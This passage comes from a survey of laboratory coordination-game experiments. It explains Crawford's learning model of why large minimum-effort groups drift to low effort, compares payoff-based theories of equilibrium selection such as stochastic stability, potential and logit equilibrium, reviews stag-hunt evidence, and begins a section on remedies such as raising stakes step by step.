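| Game | Outcome depends on the start? | Group stays once settled? | Outcome reliably bad? |
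|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort, 14–16 players | not for the starts observed | yes, while the payoffs stayed the same | yes, groups fell to the worst equilibrium |
| Median, leading version | yes | yes | below the best in six of six groups |
| Median, no premium | yes | yes | no, all equilibria paid the same |
| Continental divide | yes | yes | no, bad in five of ten groups |

Persistence is the least surprising of the three because it follows from the definition of a strict equilibrium. A large minimum-effort group that has fallen to 1 is as stuck as a median group at 4. This does not mean that the minimum-effort group could have ended elsewhere if its first round had gone differently.

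The evidence for persistence also comes from fairly short games, in which groups played for ten or 15 rounds and chose among a small number of efforts. Devetag and Ortmann describe a later experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin, in which players had 101 choices and twice as many rounds. Those players experimented mostly toward the better equilibrium, and in some versions of the game groups moved gradually upward. With only seven efforts, the smallest possible change is a sixth of the whole range, which may have discouraged players from experimenting. Devetag and Ortmann suspect that the finer choices and additional rounds of the 1997 game also encouraged some drift toward efficiency. If so, the drift was not enough to move any of the five low groups across the divide.

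To show that the outcome depends on the starting point, an experiment must compare groups that started in different places. The continental divide experiment provides the best evidence because its groups started close together and finished far apart. The 1990 experiment provides weaker evidence because none of its groups started near the top.

Two games can produce bad outcomes in the same number of groups for different reasons. In the large minimum-effort groups, effort fell from wherever it began. In the leading median game, only 15 percent of players chose 7 in the first round, and the groups stayed where they started. A better first round would have been enough for these groups to do well. In a later experiment, players bid for places in the median game before playing, and all eight groups reached effort 7.

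## 1991–1997: a learning model that explains both results

Students' first choices in the two games were broadly similar, but the large minimum-effort groups fell to 1 while the median groups stayed at their first medians. Most models of learning predict that a group will settle on some equilibrium, but it is harder to explain why the two games led to such different ones. In *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, Crawford (1995) proposed a single model that produces both patterns, and he later extended it with the economist Bruno Broseta.

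### The learning rule

The model describes each player by the effort that currently seems best to them. In the first round:

first choice = α + personal shock

In every later round:

next choice = β × (last announced number) + (1 − β) × (own last choice) + personal shock

Here α (alpha) is the average first choice. The announced number is the order statistic that determines payoffs, which is the minimum in one game and the median in the other. β (beta) is the fraction of the distance from their last choice to that number that players move. If β is 0.25, a player who chose 7 and hears that the minimum was 3 moves a quarter of the way, to 6, before any shock.

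Crawford attributes this to how players form their estimates, rather than to stubbornness. In his view, players choose the effort they currently estimate to be best, but the latest announcement is only part of the evidence behind that estimate. If β is 1, players expect the last announced number to recur. If β shrinks in a particular way over the rounds, the rule becomes fictitious play, in which players weigh all past rounds equally.

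The personal shock represents whatever leads two people to draw different conclusions from the same announcement. After hearing that the minimum was 3, one student may expect it to rise and another may expect it to fall further. The shocks average zero and are independent across players, so players can coordinate only by reacting to what they all hear.

The variance of the shocks is the model's measure of strategic uncertainty. It starts high and shrinks towards zero as players learn to predict each other.

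### Why the announced number moves

If the shocks stop after the first round, everyone moves part or all of the way towards the announced number, and nobody goes past it. In the minimum-effort game, the lowest player doesn't move and the others come down, so the minimum stays the same. In the median game, players move in from both sides and the median stays the same. Crawford proved that this holds for any group size and any order statistic. If students had differed only in their first choices, the large minimum-effort groups would have kept their first minimum in every later round.

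A small example shows the effect of continuing differences. Five players first choose 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and β is one half. The table gives their second choices in both games, with and without shocks.

| First choice | Shock | Minimum game, no shock | Minimum game, with shock | Median game, no shock | Median game, with shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | +1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
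| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | +1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| **New announcement** | | **3** | **2** | **5** | **5** |

The five shocks add up to zero, yet the minimum falls from 3 to 2. If the sign of every shock is reversed, the minimum still falls, to 2.5, because the player who began at 4 drops to that level. The median stays at 5 either way. Other shocks could move the median, but they would be as likely to raise it as to lower it.

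In the model, the minimum drifts down in large groups because players keep disagreeing about what will happen next, and the lowest guess sets the minimum for everyone. No player is biased towards low effort or expects the minimum to fall on average. According to Crawford, the minimum in the experiment was above 1, and so could fall, on 13 occasions, and it fell on nine of them.

He applies the same reasoning to the faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone is there. Members who could predict each other perfectly would have no reason to settle on a late start. But real members arrive at different times, and those who had to wait come a little later next time. By the time they learn to predict each other, they are all arriving later than any of them wanted.

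### Why early shocks last

In the example, the group's first minimum was 3. If the shocks stopped after the second round, everyone would move towards 2, and the minimum would stay at 2 for the rest of the game, even after the disagreement that lowered it had ended.

The same is true of every shock in the model. Crawford likened the path of the announced number to a random walk whose steps get smaller, and which tends downward in the large minimum-effort game. He also proved that the group is certain to end at an equilibrium if the shocks die out fast enough for their variances to add up to a finite total, which is the model's version of lock-in. If the shocks never died out, play would keep moving between equilibria and the early rounds would eventually stop mattering, as they do in models with permanent noise.

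Once a group has settled, its choices show little about how it got there. If nine people all choose 4 in the last round, an observer cannot tell from that round whether they began at 4 or drifted down from 6. Crawford (1998) made this point in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection* with the sentence "Equilibrium covers the tracks of history," adapted from a line in a book by Stephen Jay Gould.

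### The formula for the final outcome

The model also gives an approximate formula for where a group will end up on average:

average final effort = α + μ × β × S

The term μ (mu) depends on the rules of the game. If n players' deviations from the average follow a bell curve, μ is the expected position of the player whose choice counts, in standard deviations from the middle. It is −1.74 for the lowest of 15 players and, because the curve is symmetrical, zero for the median player.

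S measures how much the players disagree over the whole game. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the standard deviation of players' personal deviations, including what remains of earlier shocks. A standard deviation that started at 2 effort levels and shrank by a fifth every round would give an S of 10.

The formula adds up the falls in average effort from round to round. If the spread in some round is 2, the lowest of 15 players is on average 1.74 × 2, or about 3.5 levels, below the middle of the group. If β is 0.25, everyone then moves a quarter of that distance, so average effort falls by 0.87. Effort falls again in the next round, by a similar but smaller amount. The total drift is μ × β × S.

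For the large minimum-effort game, Crawford estimated an α of 5.45 and a β of 0.25. He found S hard to estimate in this game but thought it very unlikely to be below 10. With that low value, the formula gives:

5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10

A larger S would give a lower number, which in practice means effort 1, the minimum. This matches what happened. But the result depends heavily on S, the least certain of the estimates. If S were 5, the formula would give 3.28, and a group would end nearer the middle of the scale than the bottom.

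The large minimum-effort groups made higher first choices on average than the random pairs or the groups in the leading median game, so low initial expectations cannot explain why the large groups did worst.

The formula also separates the effect of group size from the effect of the order statistic. The next table holds α, β and S at 5.45, 0.25 and 10 and varies only μ, using standard values for the bell curve.

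| Players | Whose effort counts | μ | Average final effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | lowest | −0.56 | 4.0 |
| 6 | lowest | −1.27 | 2.3 |
| 9 | lowest | −1.49 | 1.7 |
| 15 | lowest | −1.74 | 1.1 |
| 15 | second lowest | −1.25 | 2.3 |
| 15 | fourth lowest | −0.71 | 3.7 |
| 15 | median | 0 | 5.5 |

Moving from two players to six lowers the outcome more than moving from six to 15, which is consistent with real groups of six, whose effort fell towards the lowest level. In the table, six players do not reach an effort of 1, but an S of 14 would be enough to take them there too.

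Groups do considerably better when a few people can fall behind without holding up the rest. When payoffs depend on the fourth-lowest effort, a group of 15 does about as well as a pair whose payoffs depend on the lower effort.

A group that began near the top would not necessarily stay there. With an α of 7 and the same S of 10, the formula gives 2.65, but with an S of 2 it gives 6.13. In the model, a high start helps little unless players are also more certain about each other than the students in 1990 were. Both figures are extrapolations beyond the groups used for the estimates.

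### The games without drift

In the median games, μ is zero, so the formula reduces to α and the average group ends where it began. The same holds for the random pairs, whose best choice was the pool's median. These are Crawford's estimates of α:

| Game | Average first choice (α) |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 4.30 |
| Median, leading version | 4.75 |
| Median, no premium | 4.71 |
| Median, flat penalty | 6.26 |

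Zero drift means that ups and downs cancel out across many groups, but a single group can still move away from its first median if several members err in the same direction. Crawford used the estimated model to calculate that the first median explains 46 percent of the variation in final medians in the leading version, 58 percent in the version with no premium and 81 percent in the version with a flat penalty. Later rounds account for the rest, and their contributions shrink quickly.

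By these figures, some of the twelve groups should have ended away from their first median, but none did. Crawford concludes that the twelve trials somewhat overstate how strongly the outcome depends on history. His caution applies mainly to the first round's importance, because the model's second and third rounds are also part of a group's history, and shocks in those rounds have equally lasting effects.

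Early shocks persist in the large minimum-effort game too, but there the drift outweighs them. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioral Economics*, reports that play converged to the lowest effort in all 500 of his simulations of the estimated model for that game.

### Drift in the other direction

If the effort that counts is above the median, μ is positive and the drift should be upward. In the 1993 experiment, for example, eighteen people bid for nine places in the median game in each round, and every group reached effort 7.

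Crawford and Broseta argued that the auction changed the game in two ways. First, it selected the optimists, because people who expected high efforts were willing to pay more for a place. If the nine most optimistic of the 18 play, their median is the fifth-highest effort in the pool, well above the median of all 18. Efforts therefore drift upward even though the nine players are in a median game. They estimated that this selection accounts for about half of the improvement.

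The other half came from what players inferred from the price, which economists call forward induction. Someone who pays more than a mediocre equilibrium would return presumably expects a better one, and the other players can draw the same conclusion before they choose their efforts.

The extension is useful because it applies the same kind of learning rule to a game with a very different result. But it adds a bidding equation and new estimates, so it is a weaker test than using an unchanged model to predict the auction results in advance.

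### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The main alternative among learning models was reinforcement learning, which psychologists had developed largely to describe the behavior of laboratory animals. In Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's 1995 version, players repeat choices that have paid well, without considering what their other choices would have paid.

The 1990 payoffs illustrate the difference. A student who chooses 6 when the minimum is 2 earns 40 cents. A reinforcement learner learns only about effort 6 from this. A student who has read the payoff table also knows that effort 2 would have paid 80 cents, and can switch to it immediately. Crawford's rule includes this knowledge, because players move towards the best reply whether or not they have tried it.

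Crawford reports that reinforcement learning makes players in these games adjust about ten times too slowly. Changing the model's parameters to speed up learning does not solve the problem, because it upsets the balance between the regular and random parts of the adjustment. Roth found that the model matched the behavior of large minimum-effort groups much better when its players adjusted as if they had made the most successful choice in the group. In effect, this gives them much of the information that players in Crawford's model get from the payoff table.

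The two approaches differ less in the long run. Crawford cites Ed Hopkins's result that certain versions of reinforcement learning and fictitious play move in the same direction on average. He infers that the exact learning rule matters mainly because it affects how likely a group is to jump from one basin of attraction to another.

A hybrid of reinforcement learning and Crawford's rule may describe individuals best. In Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's model, players also consider the payoffs other choices would have earned them, with a weight that ranges from zero, as in reinforcement learning, to one, as in Crawford's rule. Estimates of this weight from various games are typically around one half. In 1998 they found that the model fitted van Huyck and his co-authors' data somewhat better than a rule based purely on beliefs. This result counts against the details of Crawford's rule more than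 against his explanation of drift, which mainly requires that players move towards the announced number and keep disagreeing about what comes next.

### Limits of the model

Crawford estimated the parameters after the experiments, separately for each game. The close match between his simulations and the real groups shows that the model can describe the results, which is easier than predicting them. The main contrast does not depend on a finely tuned α, though. Putting the leading median game's 4.75 into the formula for the large minimum-effort game gives 0.40, which still means effort 1. Crawford also judged that changing the order statistic affected the drift much more than players' behaviour.

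The model cannot predict how a new game will affect people's expectations. To show why theory alone is not enough, Crawford imagines players who all expect effort 7 when the group has an even number of members and effort 1 when it has an odd number. These expectations would prove correct, so game theory does not rule them out. Only knowledge of how people behave makes them absurd. For the same reason, the model measures how much players disagree at the start but does not explain why.

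It also assumes that players ignore their own influence on the announced number. This is reasonable in large groups and random pairs, but not in fixed pairs. With the parameters above, the formula predicts an effort of about 4 for an average pair, but most of the fixed pairs reached 7. Crawford sees clear evidence of strategic teaching in the fixed pairs, meaning that a player accepts low earnings for a while to draw a partner to higher effort. The model cannot produce this because its players only predict each other.

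Finally, the model treats each game separately, while people carry lessons from one game to another. In Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), people who played a random sequence of games with different order statistics responded less to the order statistic than people who played with the same one throughout.

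## 1993–2005: theories in which payoffs and noise select the equilibrium

Crawford's learning model requires experiments to estimate what players first choose and how long they go on disagreeing. In the same years, other theorists tried to predict the outcome from the payoffs and the number of players, without knowing a group's history. They all added a little randomness to the game, such as occasional mistakes or slight uncertainty about payoffs, and asked which equilibrium would remain.

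### Rare mistakes and the long run

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one such theory in 1993, and Peyton Young published another that year. As Crawford describes them, people move towards the best reply to what the population is currently doing, but occasionally someone makes a random choice instead, which the theorists called a mutation. The probability of a mutation never falls, so eventually enough people mutate at once to move the population from one equilibrium to another.

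In the long run, the share of rounds the population spends at each equilibrium does not depend on where it started. If mutations are very rare, the population usually spends nearly all its time at one equilibrium, which theorists call stochastically stable.

One finds that equilibrium by counting mutations. Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs, with a stag worth 1,000 and a safe catch worth 800. A hunter will then go for the stag only if more than 80 percent sure that the partner will too. If everyone hunts the stag, about 20 hunters must switch at once before the safe choice becomes better for the rest, whereas about 80 must switch at once to make the stag the better choice when everyone plays safe. As mutations become rarer, 80 simultaneous switches become far less likely than 20, so the population plays safe almost all the time. In simple games between random pairs, the stochastically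 stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

In 1997 Jack Robles worked out the stochastically stable equilibria of games in which an order statistic determines payoffs. The count is simple if 15 players choose between efforts 7 and 1 and always reply to the last announced number:

| Whose effort counts | Players who must drop at once to leave effort 7 | Players who must rise at once to leave effort 1 |
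|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 15 |
| Fourth lowest | 4 | 12 |
| Seventh lowest | 7 | 9 |
| Median | 8 | 8 |
| Ninth lowest | 9 | 7 |

When payoffs depend on an effort ranked below the group's median, the group's effort falls more easily than it rises, and the lowest effort is stochastically stable. The highest effort is stochastically stable when the relevant rank is above the median, and every equilibrium keeps some probability when it is the median itself. These predictions agree with the fall in effort in the large minimum-effort groups, the variety of outcomes in the median groups, and the lack of a trend in the random pairs, whose best choice was the pool's median.

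But the theory makes the same prediction whether payoffs depend on the lowest effort among 15 players or the seventh lowest, and whether the group has three players or 300. It also concerns a very long run. If each player mutates with a probability of one in 100, seven of the 15 will mutate in the same round about once in 17 billion rounds, whereas the students in 1990 played ten rounds.

James Bergin and Barton Lipman found another weakness in 1996. They let the probability of a mutation depend on the current state, as it might if people experimented less when things were going well. With suitable probabilities, any of the equilibria could be the long-run prediction. Predicting the equilibrium therefore requires knowing something about people's mistakes as well as the payoffs.

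### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) assumed that players make no mistakes but are slightly unsure about the payoffs.

A two-player stag hunt shows how such an argument works. The stag pays 2 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise. Neither hunter knows exactly what a rabbit is worth, and each has a separate, slightly inaccurate estimate. A hunter whose estimate is well above 2 hunts rabbits whatever the partner does. A hunter whose estimate is just below 2 has about an even chance of facing a partner with a higher estimate, who will hunt rabbits. The stag is then worth only about 1 on average, so this hunter prefers rabbits too. The same reasoning applies to a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, and continues down to an estimate of 1, where an even chance of a stag is as good as a rabbit. A similar argument starts from hunters who think a rabbit is worth less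 than nothing and works upward to the same point. Hunters therefore hunt rabbits if their estimates are above 1 and the stag if they are below it.

If catching the stag takes all n hunters, a hunter at the dividing line has a one in n chance of holding the highest estimate, in which case all the others hunt the stag. Hunting the stag is therefore worth 2/n on average, which puts the dividing line at 1 for a pair, 0.67 for three hunters and 0.13 for 15. If a rabbit is worth 1, as in Crawford's example, a pair is exactly on the line and every larger group hunts rabbits.

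Crawford doubts that people reason this way, because each step depends on the one before and players in experiments seldom go more than a few steps. He adds that when the uncertainty about payoffs is larger, the model's predictions vary with group size and the order statistic much as real behaviour does, but its players keep choosing both efforts fairly often, while most real groups settled on one. In his view, the model cannot match both facts at once.

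### The potential of the minimum-effort game

A potential is a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice. Robert Rosenthal introduced the idea in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave it a general treatment in 1996. The minimum-effort game has a potential, though many games do not.

With a again the value of a unit of the minimum and b the cost of a unit of effort, and without the constant 0.6, each player earns:

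payoff = a × (lowest effort) − b × (own effort)

The potential is:

potential = a × (lowest effort) − b × (sum of all efforts)

When one player changes effort, the other players' terms in the sum stay the same. The potential therefore changes by *a* times the change in the minimum, minus *b* times the change in that player's effort, and the player's payoff changes by the same amount. This holds for every player, so the function meets the definition of a potential.

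If all n players choose the same effort k, the minimum is k and the sum is nk, so:

potential = (a − nb) × k

The potential is greatest at the highest effort if nb is less than a, and at the lowest effort if nb is greater than a. In the 1990 payoffs, a is 20 cents and b is 10 cents. For a pair, a − nb is zero, so the potential is the same at every common effort. For a group of 15, a − nb is −130 cents, so each additional unit of common effort lowers the potential by $1.30.

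The group's total earnings rise with common effort whenever a is larger than b. The benefit of a higher minimum enters total earnings n times, once for each player, but enters the potential only once, because a player deciding whether to raise the minimum considers only their own share of the benefit.

To see why a group might move towards a higher potential, suppose 15 players go from effort 7 to effort 6 one at a time. The first to drop loses 10 cents, and each of the other 14 then gains 10 cents by following. If they then return to 7 one at a time, the first 14 each lose 10 cents and only the last one gains. If people usually move towards higher payoffs but sometimes make mistakes, the group needs one mistake to go down and 14 to go up, while a pair needs one in either direction.

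The potential also depends on how much a player loses by making a mistake, which the mutation count does not. Suppose effort costs only 2 cents a unit in a group of five that stays together. The first player to drop from 7 to 6 loses 18 cents, while the other four gain only 2 cents each by following. The potential is therefore highest at effort 7. Effort 1 is still stochastically stable by the mutation count, because one player lowering their effort is enough to make the others follow.

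In symmetric games with two players and two actions, the equilibrium with the highest potential is the risk-dominant one. In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) use the potential to extend risk dominance to larger groups and more actions. They point out that nb was about seven times a in the large groups of 1990 and zero when effort was free. These extreme values may explain why the students moved so far in both cases. The potential is neutral for pairs, which also fits the lack of a trend among the pairs with changing partners.

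### Logit equilibrium

The potential alone selects one effort for everybody, but real choices vary more. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed an equilibrium in which players choose better actions more often, but not always, and expect others to do the same. In the most common version, the logit equilibrium, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ), where μ is an error parameter. (This is not the μ in Crawford's formula.) Players almost always choose the best action when μ is close to zero, and choose almost at random when it is very large.

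Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, applied this idea to a minimum-effort game in which players can choose any effort within a range, including fractions. In units that make a equal to 1, let c be the cost of effort. The distribution of efforts must then satisfy:

μ × f′(e) = f(e) × [(1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c]

Here f(e) measures how common effort e is, f′(e) is the rate at which this changes as e rises, and F(e) is the probability that a player chooses less than e. The term (1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other players choose more than e, in which case a little more effort from this player would raise the minimum. Subtracting the cost gives the expected gain from a little more effort. So f(e) rises with e where this gain is positive and falls where it is negative. It changes more sharply when μ is smaller.

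Extra effort is nearly certain to pay at the bottom of the range and cannot pay at the top, so the most common effort lies in between, at the point where the chance that everyone else chooses a higher effort equals c. When c is one quarter, the most common effort is higher than 75 percent of all choices in a pair, but higher than only 9 percent in a group of 15.

The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, but Anderson and colleagues proved that it has only one logit equilibrium. They also showed that effort falls as its cost rises, and Crawford reports that effort falls as the number of players rises. As μ approaches zero, the logit equilibrium approaches the outcome with the highest potential. When μ is larger, the equilibrium maximises what they call stochastic potential, which is the expected potential plus μ times a measure of how spread out the choices are. Crawford notes that the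 uniqueness proof does not seem to extend to order statistics other than the minimum.

Players can reach the equilibrium without solving this equation. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), the same three economists modelled players who adjust towards higher payoffs, with normally distributed random errors. They showed that this process is stable in every game that has a potential, and that its steady state is a logit equilibrium. The errors never shrink, unlike the shocks in Crawford's model.

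### Changing the cost of effort

Any common effort is a Nash equilibrium as long as c is between zero and one, so changing c within that range should not affect predictions based only on the set of Nash equilibria. It does change how much a player loses by mistakenly choosing a different effort from the partner's. When c is one quarter, choosing 10 units too many loses 2.5 cents and choosing 10 too few loses 7.5 cents. When c is three quarters, the two losses are reversed.

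Goeree and Holt tested this with students at the University of Virginia, who chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each player earned the pair's minimum effort in cents, minus c times their own effort. Three sessions used the low cost and three used the high cost. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with a new random partner each round.

First-round choices did not differ significantly between the two treatments, and the averages started near the middle of the range. By the fifth round, the averages had clearly separated. In the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it. Choices averaged 159 in the low-cost sessions and 126 in the high-cost sessions.

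The two economists used these rounds to estimate μ at 7.4. They then used the same value to predict the results of new games with random groups of three. In some of these games, players earned the group's median effort, instead of its minimum, less c times their own effort. Unlike in the 1991 median game, players paid for effort even when they matched the median.

| Game | Cost c | Average effort in the logit model | Average effort in the last three rounds |
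|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, minimum | 0.25 | 154 (fitted) | 159 |
| Pairs, minimum | 0.75 | 126 (fitted) | 126 |
| Threes, minimum | 0.10 | 154 | stuck at about 170 |
| Threes, minimum | 0.50 | 129 | close to the prediction |
| Threes, median | 0.10 | 150 | 157 |
| Threes, median | 0.40 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Threes, median | 0.60 | 130 | 113 |

The model correctly ranked the cost conditions by effort in every game, and several of its predictions were close. Its largest errors were at the ends of the effort range. In the three-player minimum game with a low effort cost, players reached the highest effort and stayed there after the seventh round. This is the kind of lock-in Crawford describes, and a model with permanent noise cannot produce it. But in two further 20-round sessions that Goeree and Holt ran with pairs, average efforts did not move closer to the ends of the range after the sixth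 or seventh round.

An earlier article by the same two economists, published in 2001, covered a range of games, each in one version that standard theory predicts well and another that it predicts badly. In one of them, a minimum-effort game that people played only once, efforts were again high when effort cost little and low when it cost a lot, so the effect of cost does not depend on repetition.

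Goeree and Holt present the effect of cost as evidence against theories in which players reply to the efforts they have just seen. The effect is evidence against theories in which players copy their last partner. But when Crawford's players meet random partners, they reply to the whole pool, and their best effort depends on the cost. With c at one quarter, raising effort increases a player's expected payoff as long as at least a quarter of the pool will match it, so the best choice is near the 75th percentile of the pool. That is above the median, and Crawford's formula also predicts that efforts will drift upward at this cost and downward with c at three quarters. The experiment shows that payoffs influence which equilibrium players approach, but a model that includes history can explain that too.

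### The size of the incentives

Multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change the Nash equilibria, their basins of attraction, or which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the logit model, though, it has the same effect as dividing μ by ten, because players respond to differences in payoffs and are less likely to miss larger ones.

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck studied a related effect in 2001 with three stag hunts. In all three, a player had to be more than 80 percent sure that the partner would choose stag to expect a higher payoff from choosing it too. The games differed in how much a player lost by choosing wrongly. A player who deviated alone from the better equilibrium lost 2, 0.2 and 0.09 times the gap between the two equilibrium payoffs, respectively, and one who deviated alone from the safe equilibrium lost 8, 0.8 and 0.36 times that gap. Each game had eight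 sessions of eight people, who played 75 rounds with random partners.

When losses were larger, players responded more strongly to what others had done, and sessions settled sooner and more often at the safe equilibrium. Judging by the basins of attraction alone, one would have expected no difference between the three games. The result fits the logit model's assumption that people make mistakes less often when they lose more by them.

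### Stag hunts and basins of attraction

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, collected the data from eight stag-hunt experiments with changing partners, including that one, for a total of 970 people and 18 combinations of design and payoffs. They measured the stag's basin of attraction as the highest probability that the partner plays safe for which hunting the stag is still the best reply. The stag is risk-dominant when this probability is above one half.

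By the eighth round, most players chose stag in both treatments in which it was risk-dominant. In the other treatments, the share choosing stag ranged from zero to 100 percent across sessions. Players generally chose stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this relation grew stronger with experience. However, nearly three quarters of the treatments had basins between one fifth and one third, which left little variation to study.

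They therefore ran a new experiment in which each participant played 16 stag hunts in every round, with a partner they had not met before. Both players earned 90 points at the better equilibrium and 60 at the safe one, and the games differed in what players earned when their choices did not match. This table gives results for eight of the games in the main treatment, which had 70 participants:

| Stag's basin of attraction | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
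|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.39 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.47 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.77 | 84% | 97% |

Basin size clearly affected choices, though mostly once the stag was risk-dominant. One exception was that more people chose the stag in the game with a basin of 0.20 than in the game with a basin of 0.53. In the 0.20 game, a lone stag hunter lost only 20 points and a lone deserter only 5, so the small losses from mistakes may have kept choices close to even.

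Some of the variation did not come from payoffs. In the game with a basin of 0.57, the share of people choosing stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. Stag hunting was also more common in separate sessions where people played only one game than when the same game was one of 16. In these single-game sessions, it rose to a high level even with a basin of 0.39. Dal Bó and colleagues also paid some participants in lottery tickets, a method meant to remove the effect of risk aversion, and this made little difference. Risk aversion therefore does not seem to explain why risk dominance predicted behavior badly in some games.

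An equilibrium's basin of attraction depends on how players learn as well as on the payoffs. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares learning based on beliefs about others with learning through cultural transmission. In its model, as the stakes grow without limit, cultural learning always leads to an efficient equilibrium and belief-based learning never does.

### The argument over history

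Crawford's main objection in 1997 was that these theories reach precise predictions by assuming away what made the experiments interesting. Some rule out uncertainty about the other players, and others let permanent noise wipe out the effect of early rounds. He thought they could match the results of a history-dependent process only by coincidence.

Crawford concedes that the long-run predictions agree roughly with the experiments, and that no finite amount of data could refute them. For him the real question is how fast the noise disappears. Robles had shown in 1995, for populations that meet in random pairs, that if the noise shrinks to zero slowly, the population ends up where the long-run theory predicts, but if it shrinks fast enough, the population locks in at an equilibrium that depends on its history. Crawford expects permanent noise mainly where new uncertainty arises every round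 or where people keep joining and leaving.

The argument for payoff-based theories is that they can predict behavior in a game before anyone has played it. Crawford fitted his model to each game after it was played, while Goeree and Holt estimated one parameter from two-player games and used it to predict games with three players and a different order statistic. That is a harder test, although the new games used the same range of efforts and students from the same university.

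Goeree and Holt also acknowledge that their model does not account for differences between sessions. One of their high-cost sessions ended at an average of 112, while the other two ended at 131 and 135. Choices in the first of these had been more extreme from the beginning, and Goeree and Holt think its members became more pessimistic about each other. The model predicts 126 for all three sessions, so it predicted their average much better than it predicted each session separately.

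The two kinds of theory are most useful for different questions. The cost of effort and the number of players are good guides to the average result of many groups in a new game, but predicting where one particular group will end requires observing its first rounds, as the continental divide game showed.

### Noise that differs between games and people

In *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that a model with one fixed level of noise has trouble explaining why people play close to a Nash equilibrium in one game and far from it in a similar one. They keep the noise fixed but add a bonus to the value of actions that stand out, which could be Schelling's focal points or choices that people are unlikely to regret. Their examples are mostly games of conflict, but labels can also matter in coordination games. Goeree and Holt had picked the range from 110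 to 170 partly to avoid prominent numbers such as 100.

Li, Cong and Wang (2018), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, studied two-player games in an evolving population, where successful strategies spread and mutations are random. High effort is favoured when its cost is below one half, the same threshold as with the potential. If the population is divided into many sets and individuals interact only within their own set, high effort can also spread at higher costs, because individuals who make a high effort can cluster together.

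Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, assumed that newcomers observe a few members of the population and choose the best reply to what they see. In one of their examples, two players earn 1.2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If every newcomer observes two people, the population moves to A as long as somebody plays it at the start, because a single A in the sample makes A the better choice. If newcomers observe three people instead, they choose the majority action in their sample, and the population goes to whichever action more than half of it plays at the start. With the same payoffs, sample size therefore determines whether history matters.

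Arigapudi and colleagues proved that a population cannot remain stably divided between the two actions if everyone observes the same number of people and that number is larger than one. It can if some people have small samples and others large ones. Suppose that 60 percent of newcomers observe two people and 40 percent know exactly what the population is doing. If a third of the population plays A, the well-informed newcomers choose B. Five in nine of those who observe two people see at least one A and choose A. These newcomers make up a third of the total, so the division persists, and the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In 44 percent of meetings, the two players choose different actions and earn nothing.

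## Since 1992: starting groups on a good equilibrium and moving them off a bad one

If a group's early rounds shape its later ones, an experimenter should be able to improve the outcome by changing the early ones. Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to raise effort in two ways. Some set out to make high effort the precedent before anyone had a reason to doubt it. Others waited until a group had fallen to the lowest effort and then tried to bring it back up.

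Starting a group on a good equilibrium and moving it off a bad one both depend on how much effort players expect from the least cooperative member of their group. If a is again the value of a unit of the minimum and b the cost of a unit of effort, another unit of effort raises a player's expected payoff only when the probability that all the others will match it is above b/a. A remedy can lower this threshold by reducing b or increasing a, or it can raise the probability.

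Persuading most of the group is not enough. Suppose eight of a player's nine partners are certain to choose 7, while the ninth will choose 7 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. Under the 1990 payoffs, the player still earns more on average by choosing 1 than 7.

### Raising the stakes slowly

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested whether groups can work their way up to a demanding task. They put 256 people in Beijing, mostly students, into groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and contributed either a fixed number of them, called the stake, or nothing. If all four contributed, each got the stake back plus an equal amount. If anyone contributed nothing, the contributors lost their stakes. Players then learned only whether all four had contributed.

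The first six rounds differed, but in the last six every group faced the same high stake, which was 14 points in nearly all sessions. The table counts a group as successful if all four members contributed.

| Stake in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Successful groups in round 7 | Successful groups in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 14 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

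A contributor gains the stake if everyone else contributes and loses it otherwise. Contributing is therefore profitable on average when the chance that all the others contribute is above one half, whatever the stake. More than 90 percent of players contributed in the first round when the stake was 2, and only about 60 percent did when it was 14. If players contribute independently at these rates, the chance that all three of a player's partners contribute is about 73 percent at the low stake and 22 percent at the high one, so contributing was profitable on average only at the low stake.

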